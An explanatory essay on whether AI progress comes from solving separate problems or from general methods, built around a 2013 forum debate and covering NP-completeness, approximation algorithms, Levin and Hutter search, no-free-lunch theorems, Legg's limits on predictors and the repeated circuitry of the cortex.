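# Is AI progress a matter of solving many separate problems or of finding one general method?

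## What does it mean to say that AI research proves theorems one at a time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. Work on it began in the 1950s, and for most of the decades since, success at one task did little to advance the others. Nobody could turn a program that beat chess champions into a translator without starting again. Researchers call such systems narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is their term for a system that could do the whole range of intellectual work a person can do, though they disagree about what would qualify and how near it is.

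They also disagree about how AI gets better. The piecemeal view is that AI advances as people solve separate problems, each of which needs its own work and gives little help with the next. The general-method view is that AI advances mainly when people find methods that work across many problems and scale them up with more data and computation. This disagreement affects how people forecast AI progress. To predict when AI will manage a given job, someone who holds the piecemeal view has to look at that job and who is working on it, while someone who holds the general-method view can mostly follow a few methods and their funding.

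In a 2013 web forum argument, one commenter compared AI research to proving a long list of unrelated theorems one at a time instead of looking for an algorithm that could prove them all. This version of the piecemeal view is fairly easy to test.

### A thread about self-modifying AI

The argument about theorem lists began with a paper on another subject, posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, had shared an early draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Marcello Herreshoff wanted to know how an AI that builds other AIs could have grounds to trust its descendants to keep its goals. According to LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents*, trust in a purely logical setting means a formal proof that whatever the descendants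 conclude will be true, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to such a proof.

One critic, who had read two pages, doubted that the problem had much to do with safe AI. He wrote that nobody knew what a self-improving AI would look like, and that one could just as well model it on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that tracks which of its rules of thumb win games and adjusts them accordingly. If there were, say, ten billion such models and no reason to prefer any of them, he argued, work on any single one would almost certainly be wasted.

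That objection depends on the claim that nobody had yet found a path to AGI. Another participant summarized the critic as believing that AI had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years. In the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the critic accepted most of the summary but replaced "no progress" with "not enough progress for there to be a known research program" that had a reasonable chance of success. He was also highly confident that some recent advances in narrow AI would contribute to AGI if it ever came, though not necessarily in a foreseeable way. So he was less committed to the piecemeal view than his comparison with theorems alone would suggest. When pressed on the sixty years, he named chess programs, search engines that complete a query, machine translation, driverless cars and speech recognition as real advances. He thought they had together made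 a little progress towards general AI.

He based this mostly on the impression he got from three graduate students in machine learning (the part of AI in which programs improve by adjusting to data) and from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist with many AI colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He added that he would expect at least some of the scientists he knew to have heard of any promising plan for AGI. A commenter who thought he was probably one of the three students replied in the thread that it was too strong to say there had been zero progress, but he agreed that most machine-learning research was not relevant to AGI and was not aimed at it.

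A defender of the MIRI paper also granted this but thought it harmless, since it would be enough if a tiny fraction of papers moved AGI forward. Suppose that one paper in ten thousand contains a method that later works nearly everywhere. Someone who samples the field at random will see only piecemeal work, and will misjudge where the field is going despite being right about the typical paper. The critic asked, and said he did not mean it rhetorically, which papers counted as progress towards AGI. This was the right question, but it was hard to answer in 2013 because people can see how broadly a method works only after they have tried it on many problems.

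### The comparison, step by step

The critic presented his main argument as an impression and warned that he was far outside his expertise. He thought impressive AI rested on some combination of brute-force computation and "task specific algorithms generated by humans". Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits this description. It searched through enormous numbers of positions, and its builders had worked out by hand much of what made a position good or bad. Neither method seemed to him to have anything to do with how people draw inferences.

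He then named six theorems that a general AI should be able to prove: the classification of finite simple groups, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, monstrous moonshine, the Weil conjectures, the geometrization conjecture, and the virtual Haken conjecture. He added "thousands of other such statements" to the list. He saw AI research as similar to working on these one at a time.

Two of the six theorems, the classification of finite simple groups and the Atiyah–Singer theorem, illustrate this. Finite simple groups are the indivisible building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, and the classification lists them all as a few infinite families and 26 exceptions. The Atiyah–Singer theorem concerns a certain class of differential equations on curved spaces, written Df = g. Each equation has an index, which is the number of independent solutions of Df = 0 minus the number of independent conditions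 g must meet for Df = g to have a solution. The theorem equates this index, which belongs to calculus, with a number calculated from the shape of the space and the leading terms of D. A mathematician could spend a career on the classification and be hardly any closer to proving the Atiyah–Singer theorem. The critic allowed that work on the groups might reveal some useful structure, but he expected it to help only a little.

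Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A general AI would be able to handle problems in unrelated fields, and would devise for each the algorithm it needs.
2. The impressive AI systems that exist each handle one task, by brute force and by algorithms that people devised for that task.
3. Work on one such task gives only slight help with the next.
4. Creating something that can solve all the problems is a very different job from solving them individually.
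5. So the successes of AI, real as they are, have made only a small dent in the problem of general AI.

The claim that proving one theorem helps only slightly with another is weaker than it looks, even for the critic's own list. The geometrization and virtual Haken conjectures both concern three-dimensional spaces, and once mathematicians had proved geometrization, they had only one class of spaces, the hyperbolic ones, left to settle for virtual Haken. Monstrous moonshine is about the largest of the 26 exceptional groups, which mathematicians found while working on the classification of finite simple groups. Four of the six theorems therefore fall into two pairs in which work on one theorem helped with the other, in one case a great deal. How much one problem helps with another varies from pair to pair, and the same might be true of tasks in AI, though one would have to measure it to know.

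The description of existing systems was also a little unfair by 2013. It suits chess, but speech recognition and machine translation, both on the critic's own list of advances, already owed much of their success to statistical methods that learned regularities from recordings and translated documents. People still built a separate system for each, with a lot of engineering specific to speech or translation, but they no longer wrote by hand the rules that turned a sound into a word.

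The claim that solving all the problems is a different job from solving each of them holds up better. The critic added that the algorithm must not be over-fitted to the data, a condition that matters more today than it did then. A program is over-fitted when it fits its examples so closely that it fails on others. People had already proved all six theorems by 2013, so a program could in principle store the six proofs and print them on request, which would not show that it could prove theorems itself. A fair test therefore needs theorems whose proofs were not available to the system, and the same condition applies to the AI proofs of 2025 and 2026. Still, the two jobs may be connected. Someone who has worked through a hundred proofs may notice which moves recur, and a theory of those moves would be a step towards the algorithm that the critic wanted.

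### Two replies from people who build things

The critic used a parallel from the theory of algorithms to support his comparison. One reply to that parallel came from constraint satisfaction, where a single algorithm covers a whole class of hard problems. Two other replies were about how people do AI in practice.

One participant did not see how algorithms that people write for particular tasks differ from general intelligence. People choose a problem and then design an algorithm to solve it better, and he expected no fundamental change in that arrangement. Even a great mathematician with the widest range proves theorems one at a time. If AGI arrived tomorrow and worked on protein chemistry, then on tax law, it would presumably write special-purpose programs for each, as people do now. So we can infer little about whether an intelligence is general from the fact that it produces separate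 solutions to separate problems.

The critic answered that a general intelligence can construct algorithms across domains, and that the AI of the day had not been able to. It's not clear that the two disagreed about any fact. Both could accept that the generality in the process came from the researchers, but the critic counted only the generality of the machine itself. By his standard, AI remains piecemeal as long as people have to design new algorithms for each field, and becomes less so as machines take over that work.

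The graduate student who had corrected the record instead questioned the term "task-specific". He wrote that designing a good algorithm often takes some knowledge of the field, but frequently very little. His office-mate was building a parser, a program that works out the meaning of sentences in ordinary language, without having taken any linguistics classes. The office-mate had picked up some linguistics from talks and was building on the work of people who did know the subject. The student concluded that methods tend to be fairly general but need some tuning for each task.

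This is only one anecdote, and the remark about footsteps partly weakens it as evidence. If earlier researchers had already built their linguistics into the standard way of writing parsers, a newcomer could skip the classes by relying on their knowledge. But the reply does change what the argument is about. There is a large middle ground between "every task needs its own algorithm" and "one algorithm does everything", where a shared method handles most of each task and people add something for each field. Researchers can find out how much people add and whether that amount is shrinking.

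The student also conceded that few systems worked across several domains. He was not sure this was a fundamental limit, and suspected it was a symptom of other difficulties that would ease with better methods. He mentioned latent variables, which a program has to infer because the data do not show them directly (such as which sense of "bank" a speaker means), and complex features, which are elaborate properties of an input that a program must pick out before it can do anything useful with the input.

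### Three kinds of generality

Many of the apparent disagreements in the thread arose because people meant different things by "general".

A general method is one procedure or training recipe that works on many tasks, even if people must run it again for each one. Flash cards, for example, work for learning French verbs, the bones of the hand and road signs, but each subject needs its own cards and study time, and learning the bones doesn't improve a student's French.

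A general system is one trained model that can perform many tasks without being retrained for each. A pocket knife with a blade, a corkscrew and a screwdriver is general in this sense because it does several jobs without modification, even though its set of tools is fixed.

A general learner masters new kinds of task without its developers preparing data or training for them. For example, a new employee in a small shop learns how to use the till, what is on the stock list and what the main supplier is like within a few weeks, mostly by watching and trying.

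A general method and a general system can exist without each other. Flash cards are a general method, but they produce only a series of separate skills. A pocket knife has many uses, but its maker needed no general method, just a separate design for each tool and a handle to hold them together. In principle, engineers could assemble an AI the same way, with one module for driving, another for chess and another for conversation. Each new module might take as much work as the last, since a module that steers a car wouldn't help engineers build one that talks. The machine would be a general system, but the piecemeal view would be entirely right about how it was built.

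Whether the 2013 claim was true depends on the sense of "general". For general methods it was at best half true, because much the same statistical techniques already worked for speech, translation and junk mail filtering, with new data and new training each time. It was true for general systems, as the graduate student agreed, and also for general learners. The critic's phrase about constructing algorithms across domains suggests that he meant general learners. The student's parser was an example of a general method, so it could be a sound example without refuting the critic's point.

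The claim is no longer true of general systems. A single language model (a program trained on text to produce text) can now translate a letter, repair a program and explain a clause in a lease without being retrained between tasks. This doesn't prove that it is a general learner, because its developers may have prepared a lot of training for those tasks beforehand. It also doesn't settle which view is right about how the model gained these abilities.

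### How people train a model, and where the piecemeal work can hide

In machine learning, a model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the numbers in small steps so that the formula's outputs come closer to the ones its developers want. For today's most important systems, training has two main stages.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large and varied body of data. A language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of text in web pages, books and computer code. People choose and clean the data, but they do not tell the model which subjects matter.

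Post-training prepares a pretrained model for use. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate, or let it produce its own answers and use scores of those answers as rewards.

The scoring approach is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The reward can come from a person's judgement or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

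Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, such as a few hundred competition problems with known answers.

This matters for the theorem comparison because work on one field can enter at any stage and be hard to detect in the finished model. Such work is called domain-specific tuning, and it covers any data, training, rules or software that people prepare to raise performance in one field. A company that wants its model to be good at law can add court reports to the pretraining data, or pay lawyers to write model answers for post-training. It can also adapt the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. A customer who asks the finished model about a lease can't tell whether its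 competence came from broad training or from a year's work by a team of lawyers. If training on computer code alone had made the model better at law, that would be transfer, which means improvement on one task caused by training on another. It would count directly against the critic's claim that work on one problem hardly helps with the next.

### What would count for each view

The critic wrote that he would have to re-evaluate his position entirely if he discovered significantly more progress towards AGI than he had thought. He did not say what such progress would look like, but his argument and the replies to it suggest several places to look.

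| Where to look | Would favour the general-method view | Would favour the piecemeal view |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of algorithms | One procedure does about as well as possible on a wide class of problems | Each class of problem provably needs its own procedure |
| The human mind | One learning process accounts for most of what people can learn | People rely on many separate abilities, each suited to its own kind of task |
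| History of AI | Learning methods with little knowledge of a field displace hand-built ones, in field after field | Hand-built knowledge keeps its advantage, or returns in a new form |
| General against specialised models | A general model beats models that people built for one field, at similar cost | The specialised model wins wherever someone takes the trouble to build it |
| Mathematics | One system proves new theorems in unrelated areas, with no preparation for each | Each area needs its own system, data or human guidance |
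| Transfer | Training on some tasks raises performance on distant ones | Gains stay close to the tasks in the training data |
| Scores across benchmarks | Abilities rise together, including those that nobody targeted | Abilities rise separately, each when developers turn to it |
| Sources of recent gains | Most of the gain comes from shared methods and more compute | Most of it comes from data and training that people prepared field by field |

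Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Scores could rise together because of a general method, but also because a rich company hired a separate team for every benchmark and all the teams did well in the same year. Distinguishing these cases requires tasks that no developer had prepared for, or a record of how much human work each gain took. The amount of labour needed to add a field is probably the most useful figure, and companies seldom publish it. If the hundredth field takes as much labour as the tenth, the critic's comparison still describes AI research, however many fields the finished system covers.

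## Can one algorithm solve many different problems?

In the 2013 thread, the critic supported his comparison with a claim about hard computational problems. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly found fast algorithms that solve one of these problems with very high probability or come close to the best possible answer, but that nobody could adapt such an algorithm to another of the problems and keep it fast. He thought narrow AI was in much the same position.

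He was talking about NP-complete problems, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Their results support general methods more than he suggested, though he was right on one important point.

### Translating one problem into another

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether an algorithm is practical. For 100 items, an algorithm whose steps grow as the cube takes about a million steps, while one whose steps double with each added item takes about 2^100, or 10^30, which is too many for any computer.

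NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A computer can check a coloured map quickly, but finding a valid colouring can take a very long time.

A reduction is a fast way to translate any instance of one problem, such as a particular map to be coloured, into an instance of another problem with the same answer. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be met at once. The SAT version of a map has three variables for each country, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue".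 It has a condition that each country has at least one colour, and a condition for every border and colour, such as "France and Spain are not both red". Any way of meeting all the conditions gives a proper colouring, and if there is no way to meet them, the map can't be coloured.

So a program that solves SAT also solves map colouring, and every other problem in NP once someone has written the translation. Another participant in the thread pointed out that people do this with off-the-shelf SAT solvers. According to the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people routinely use them in computer security, theorem proving and type-checking (checking a program for certain mistakes before it runs), and some planning problems turn into SAT instances with millions of variables. Nobody has shown that these solvers are fast on every instance, and most theorists believe that no algorithm could be fast on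 all of them. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The solvers do well because most instances people care about are much easier than the worst ones.

In a sense, SAT even covers the critic's six theorems. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols is a question in NP, since a computer can check a formal proof quickly. If we had a fast enough algorithm for every SAT instance, we could translate all six theorems into SAT and use that one algorithm to find their proofs, provided that proofs of manageable length exist. It would need no code about symmetry groups or curved spaces. Hardly anyone expects to find such an algorithm, because P ≠ NP is probably true. But the obstacle is then speed, not the fact that the theorems belong to different fields.

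Translating a problem into other terms can also lose shortcuts that make it faster to solve. One commenter had written software for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. His program moved clusters of cities as units, which made it much faster when there were clusters to find. He doubted that such tricks would survive translation. Work on this one problem has produced strong results. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an instance of 85,900 cities that people solved, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A general solver can accept the same problem, but people who need the best performance still tune their software for it.

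### Where the translation breaks down

The critic's algorithms that succeed with high probability could be of two kinds. One kind makes random choices and is right 90% of the time on every instance. It can also be used to solve other problems, but nobody knows of a fast one for any NP-complete problem. The other kind is right on 90% of the instances, and it may not work for other problems at all.

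A commenter gave an artificial example of a problem whose input is a string of n zeros and ones. If the string starts with exactly √n zeros (rounded down) and then a one, the task is to solve the rest as a SAT instance. Otherwise, the task is to report whether the number of ones is odd. Only one in 2,048 strings of length 100 starts in the required way, so a program that can only count ones gets almost every string right. Yet the problem is NP-complete, because putting the right number of zeros and then a one in front of any SAT instance turns it into one of the rare strings that the program can't handle.

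Approximate answers also cause difficulties in much more natural problems. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, like a choice of street corners from which guards can watch every street. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two. If you remove a vertex cover from a graph, the remaining vertices form an independent set, because an edge between two of them would have been uncovered. So finding the smallest vertex cover also gives you the largest independent set.

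Now take a graph made of 50 edges that share no vertices. Its smallest vertex cover and largest independent set each contain 50 of its 100 vertices. A well-known algorithm for vertex cover picks any uncovered edge, adds both of its ends to the cover, and repeats until every edge is covered. The result is never more than twice the smallest size, because the picked edges have no ends in common and every cover must contain at least one end of each. On this graph the algorithm picks all 50 edges and returns all 100 vertices. This is within the guarantee, but the independent set left over is empty, while the largest has 50 vertices.

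A reduction preserves the exact answer but may lose information about how close a wrong answer was. A better algorithm would not fix this in general. For some NP-complete problems, such as packing the most valuable load into a knapsack with a weight limit, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the best answer as anyone likes, but for the largest independent set, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best answer unless P = NP. Some reductions preserve closeness, but theorists have to prove this for the problems concerned.

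### One algorithm for every constraint problem

A participant nevertheless offered a counterexample, saying that a single algorithm gave the best known approximations for all constraint satisfaction problems with local constraints. When the critic asked whether this was a conglomeration of all the existing algorithms, the participant said it was not. The result comes from *Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?* (Raghavendra, 2008).

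A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) has variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, and constraints that each involve only a few variables. The task is to choose values that satisfy as many constraints as possible. One of the simplest CSPs is Max-Cut, where you divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each vertex is a variable with two values, and each edge is the constraint that its two ends should differ. Choosing each vertex's group by coin toss cuts half the edges on average.

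Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. It has two steps:

1. **Relaxation.** Replace the hard problem with an easier one that allows more solutions. Instead of putting each vertex in group +1 or group −1, give it an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, in a space with many dimensions. An edge whose arrows form an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for identical ones. Finding the arrows with the highest total score is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently to any desired accuracy.
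2. **Rounding.** Turn the arrows back into two groups. Cut the space in half at random through the centre, and put the arrows on each side into one group. Two arrows at an angle θ end up on different sides with probability θ/180°.

In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can run between two groups. The relaxation has three arrows at 120° to one another, so each edge scores 0.75 and the total is 2.25, which no real division can reach. Any random cut separates one arrow from the other two, which gives the maximum of two edges. For any angle θ between two arrows, the probability θ/180° that a random cut separates them is at least about 0.878 times their edge's score, (1 − cos θ)/2. The method therefore cuts, on average, at least about 0.878 times as many edges as the best division.

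Researchers later used similar relaxations for many other CSPs. According to *How to Round Any CSP*, all these algorithms used roughly the same relaxation, but their rounding techniques varied by problem. The graduate student in the thread described this kind of situation, where tasks share a method but each needs some added work.

Raghavendra's algorithm still uses a special rounding rule for each problem, but it finds the rule itself, so nobody has to design one by hand. It solves one standard relaxation and projects the resulting vectors onto a fixed number of random directions. It then feeds the projections into a polynomial and uses the output to set the probability of choosing each value for each variable. To find a suitable polynomial, it tries every one on a finite list that is fine enough for the accuracy required, and keeps the best solution.

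How good the result is depends partly on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Consider equations of the form x − y = c, where the arithmetic wraps around at some number p, as hours do on a clock. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, you can find it easily by picking a value for one variable, working out the variables that share an equation with it, and continuing from those. But if a few of the equations are wrong, this method can carry their errors to many other variables. According to the conjecture, for any small fraction δ there is a p for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − δ of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

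If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than Raghavendra's for any CSP, apart from an arbitrarily small error. For Max-Cut, the best possible ratio would then be 0.878. If the conjecture is false, Raghavendra's algorithm still works just as well, but a better one might exist. Raghavendra also proved, without assuming the conjecture, that his algorithm does at least as well as the best known ones for several problems with two-variable constraints, including Max-Cut. *Optimal Constant-Time Approximation Algorithms and (Unconditional) Inapproximability Results for Every Bounded-Degree CSP* (2010) gives an unconditional counterpart for much more restricted algorithms, ones that run in constant time however large the input. The conjecture was open in 2008, and the section on mathematics discusses a 2026 claim to have proved it.

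So the critic was wrong that people have to deal with each hard problem separately. The participant who raised the example expected him to reply that constraint satisfaction is just one more narrow field, and said one could go on calling things narrow all the way up to human intelligence. I think the critic would do better to point out the theorem's limits. Raghavendra notes that it doesn't cover problems with constraints that a solution must never break, such as vertex cover and three-colouring, so it doesn't apply to the example of the 100 vertices. The running time also includes a constant that depends on the problem and the accuracy, and that can be enormous.

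The best possible guarantee can also be a low standard. In one version of SAT, each condition requires at least one of three things, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Random guessing satisfies seven in eight on average, and Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. If P ≠ NP, a general method can therefore match the guarantee of every specialized polynomial-time algorithm on this problem by doing only as well as random guessing.

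### Searching through all possible programs

Raghavendra's algorithm searches a list of rounding rules. Leonid Levin had described a far more general search in 1973, over all programs. It works for any problem where one can quickly check a proposed answer, including finding formal proofs.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple variant of Levin's search. It lists all programs in some order, then runs the first on every second step, the second on every second step of those that remain, and so on, which gives the schedule 1213121412131215. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it's right. If the kth program would have found the answer by itself, the search finds it in about 2^k times as many steps. Levin's version allocates time according to program length instead, so the factor for a program of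 l bits is 2^l.

The factor does not depend on the size of the instance, so as instances grow, Levin's search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows what that program is. The critic's algorithm that could prove all the theorems therefore already exists, and it isn't over-fitted to anything. But if the right program is only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the factor is about 10^30, and a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could need about 40,000 years for each step the right program takes.

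Hutter found a way to replace the huge multiplier with a factor of 5. The main idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) puts it in its summary, is to search the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it. Three processes then run side by side:

- One process, with 10% of the computing time, lists all formal proofs and picks out those which establish that some program meets the specification and finishes within a certain time.
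- Another, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the input at hand, to see which program has the lowest.
- The last one, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit t(x) on input x, and let s(x) be the time needed to calculate that limit. Hutter proved that his algorithm finishes within

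5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. He used matrix multiplication as an example. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes on the order of n^2.81. If there's a still faster one that takes, say, n² log n steps up to a constant, and a proof of this exists, then Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of 5 of it for large enough tables, although nobody has discovered it.

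The difficulty is the size of the constants, which Hutter called "tremendous". The constant c is more than 40·2^(L+1), where L is the length in bits of the proof that p works. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10^302 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Hutter noted that a modified version would have to run these steps only for the first input, and that better theorem-provers could reduce their number. He added that researchers had used Levin's search successfully on some learning problems despite its constant.

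Hutter's theorem also has a limit that faster computers would not remove. He wrote that it "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems. People can't formally specify what counts as success in translating a poem or comforting a patient, so no program can be proved to achieve it. Much of what people want from AI is like this, which is why learning from examples matters so much.

### No free lunch

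There are also theorems about how general a method for learning from examples can be, and at first they seem to support the view that AI progress means solving many separate problems. For example, three boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, and you have to predict the colour of the third ball after opening the first two boxes. One rule predicts the same colour as in box 2, and another predicts the opposite colour.

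| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | "Same as box 2" | "Opposite of box 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | right | wrong |
| red | red | blue | wrong | right |
| red | blue | red | wrong | right |
| red | blue | blue | right | wrong |
| blue | red | red | right | wrong |
| blue | red | blue | wrong | right |
| blue | blue | red | wrong | right |
| blue | blue | blue | right | wrong |

Both rules are right about the third box in four of the eight cases, and so is every other rule, because whatever the first two boxes contain, the third is red in one case and blue in another. The same holds for any number of boxes. If every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, every learner is right half the time on examples it has not seen.

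*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a similar result for algorithms that search for the lowest value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Averaged over all possible functions, any two such algorithms perform equally well after trying the same number of different inputs. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must therefore do worse than it on others. People often take this to mean that every field needs its own algorithm.

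The theorems depend on averaging over all possible problems with equal weight. If whoever fills the boxes always uses a single colour, only the first and last rows of the table can occur, and "same as box 2" is always right. Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face are never spread evenly in this way. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among its inputs gives a function that is also in the set. Maps of land height don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights of the Alps from point to point would give a field of spikes unlike any landscape on Earth. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problem classes of practical interest are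 unlikely to meet it either.

Wolpert and Macready had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a problem's structure helps only if people know what it is and choose an algorithm that fits it. Averaged over all possible kinds of structure, all algorithms again perform equally well. On their account, algorithms for the travelling salesman problem work well because years of research have fitted them to the instances that interest researchers. This is a stronger argument for the piecemeal view than the theorem alone, because each field might have its own structure that people must discover separately.

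Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that different problems share much of their structure, and that what they share is simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no description is much shorter than the full list. Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses, and at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average that counts all possible problems equally is therefore an average over noise, from which nobody can learn anything. Real data sets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal.

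The other half of their argument is that neural networks, the models behind most current AI, also favour simplicity, even on kinds of data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the numbers into small pictures, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables lacked the spatial layout that such networks are built to exploit, the networks found enough regularity for the researchers to prove that they would do well on new rows. In another test, language models continuing sequences of numbers favoured continuations that short formulas can generate. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, showed this preference strongly, and its larger and better versions showed it more strongly. Even untrained models, whose settings were random, showed some of it.

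This is good evidence that one learner can do better than chance in many unrelated fields, which the popular reading of the no-free-lunch theorems would rule out. It is weaker evidence about how much it helps to add human knowledge of a field. An image network that predicts airline delays may still do worse than a program written by someone who knows airlines. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a computer can easily test many learners on held-back data and pick the best, so even choosing a specialised model takes less human work than people assume.

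*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats the question as one of degree. Its author would expect a single compact algorithm to work better the more structure the world's problems have for it to exploit. With less structure, general intelligence would have to be more of a collection of narrow algorithms. A commenter objected that a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes has plenty of structure to exploit, yet every spike has to be located separately. He suggested that the best way to deal with such a world might be a general way of learning specialised processes, rather than a single process or a fixed collection. Raghavendra's search for a rounding rule and Hutter's search for a program both fit this description.

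### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Even in a world of simple patterns, a general method can only be so simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

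For every predictor of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. For example, suppose a predictor first predicts 0 and afterwards predicts that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence then starts with 1. The predictor next predicts another 1, so the second symbol is 0, and the sequence continues as 101010..., which is an easy pattern to predict. In general, a program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

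A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that contradicts its every prediction would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this complexity exist, so a powerful predictor is possible, but it can't be a short program.

However, the sequences that force predictors to be complex are very strange. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth symbol, at least from some point on. Any sequence outside this class is practically impossible to compute, so nobody will meet one. The theorem that some sequences require complex predictors still matters in practice, because this simple predictor is too slow to use. It runs all programs of up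 to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so after 50 symbols the next prediction takes about 5 × 10^30 steps. Legg points out that a similar theorem holds if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a predicted symbol takes almost no time. Any predictor fast enough to use can therefore be defeated by sequences that are almost as fast to generate.

Legg's other main result is that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold above which it can't prove that any particular predictor can learn all sequences up to a given complexity, even though such predictors exist. He puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits under reasonable assumptions. Legg concluded that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

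Legg's theorem shows that a finished predictor cannot be both simple and powerful in his sense. It doesn't support the piecemeal view, because it leaves open whether the predictor's complexity comes from a general training method or from the work of many specialist teams. The program that trains a large neural network can be short, for example, even though the trained network contains billions of numbers learned from data.

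### What is left for experiment

General methods are therefore possible in theory. They already exist for well-specified problems, and for some large classes of these they are, or may be, as good as any efficient algorithm can be. No theorem discussed here implies that people must do separate work for each field that matters in practice. But no method can do well on every conceivable problem, and the universal methods we can write down are far too slow to use.

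The two views disagree mostly about quantities that these theorems leave out. Statements about how running time grows ignore constant factors, even a factor of 10^30, which determines whether anyone can use the algorithm. Theorists also can't derive how much structure law shares with chemistry, or how much a specialist's knowledge helps with a given amount of data and compute. People have to measure these things on existing learners, of which the human mind is the oldest available for study.

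## Is the human mind an example of a general method?

The critic in the 2013 thread took for granted that people have something like one robust algorithm that they apply to many tasks. This assumption combines two claims. Hardly anyone disputes that a person can learn a wide range of things, though people disagree about how wide. It is much less certain that people learn them all by one process rather than by a collection of processes that each evolved for its own purpose.

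### One circuit, repeated

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and people use it to see, hear, plan and talk. Its regions look surprisingly alike under a microscope, with similar layers and similar kinds of cell in narrow vertical columns. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that all regions perform the same basic operation, and that one handles sight and another hearing only because their connections differ. If so, evolution produced a general method, which the large human cortex applies to many different tasks.

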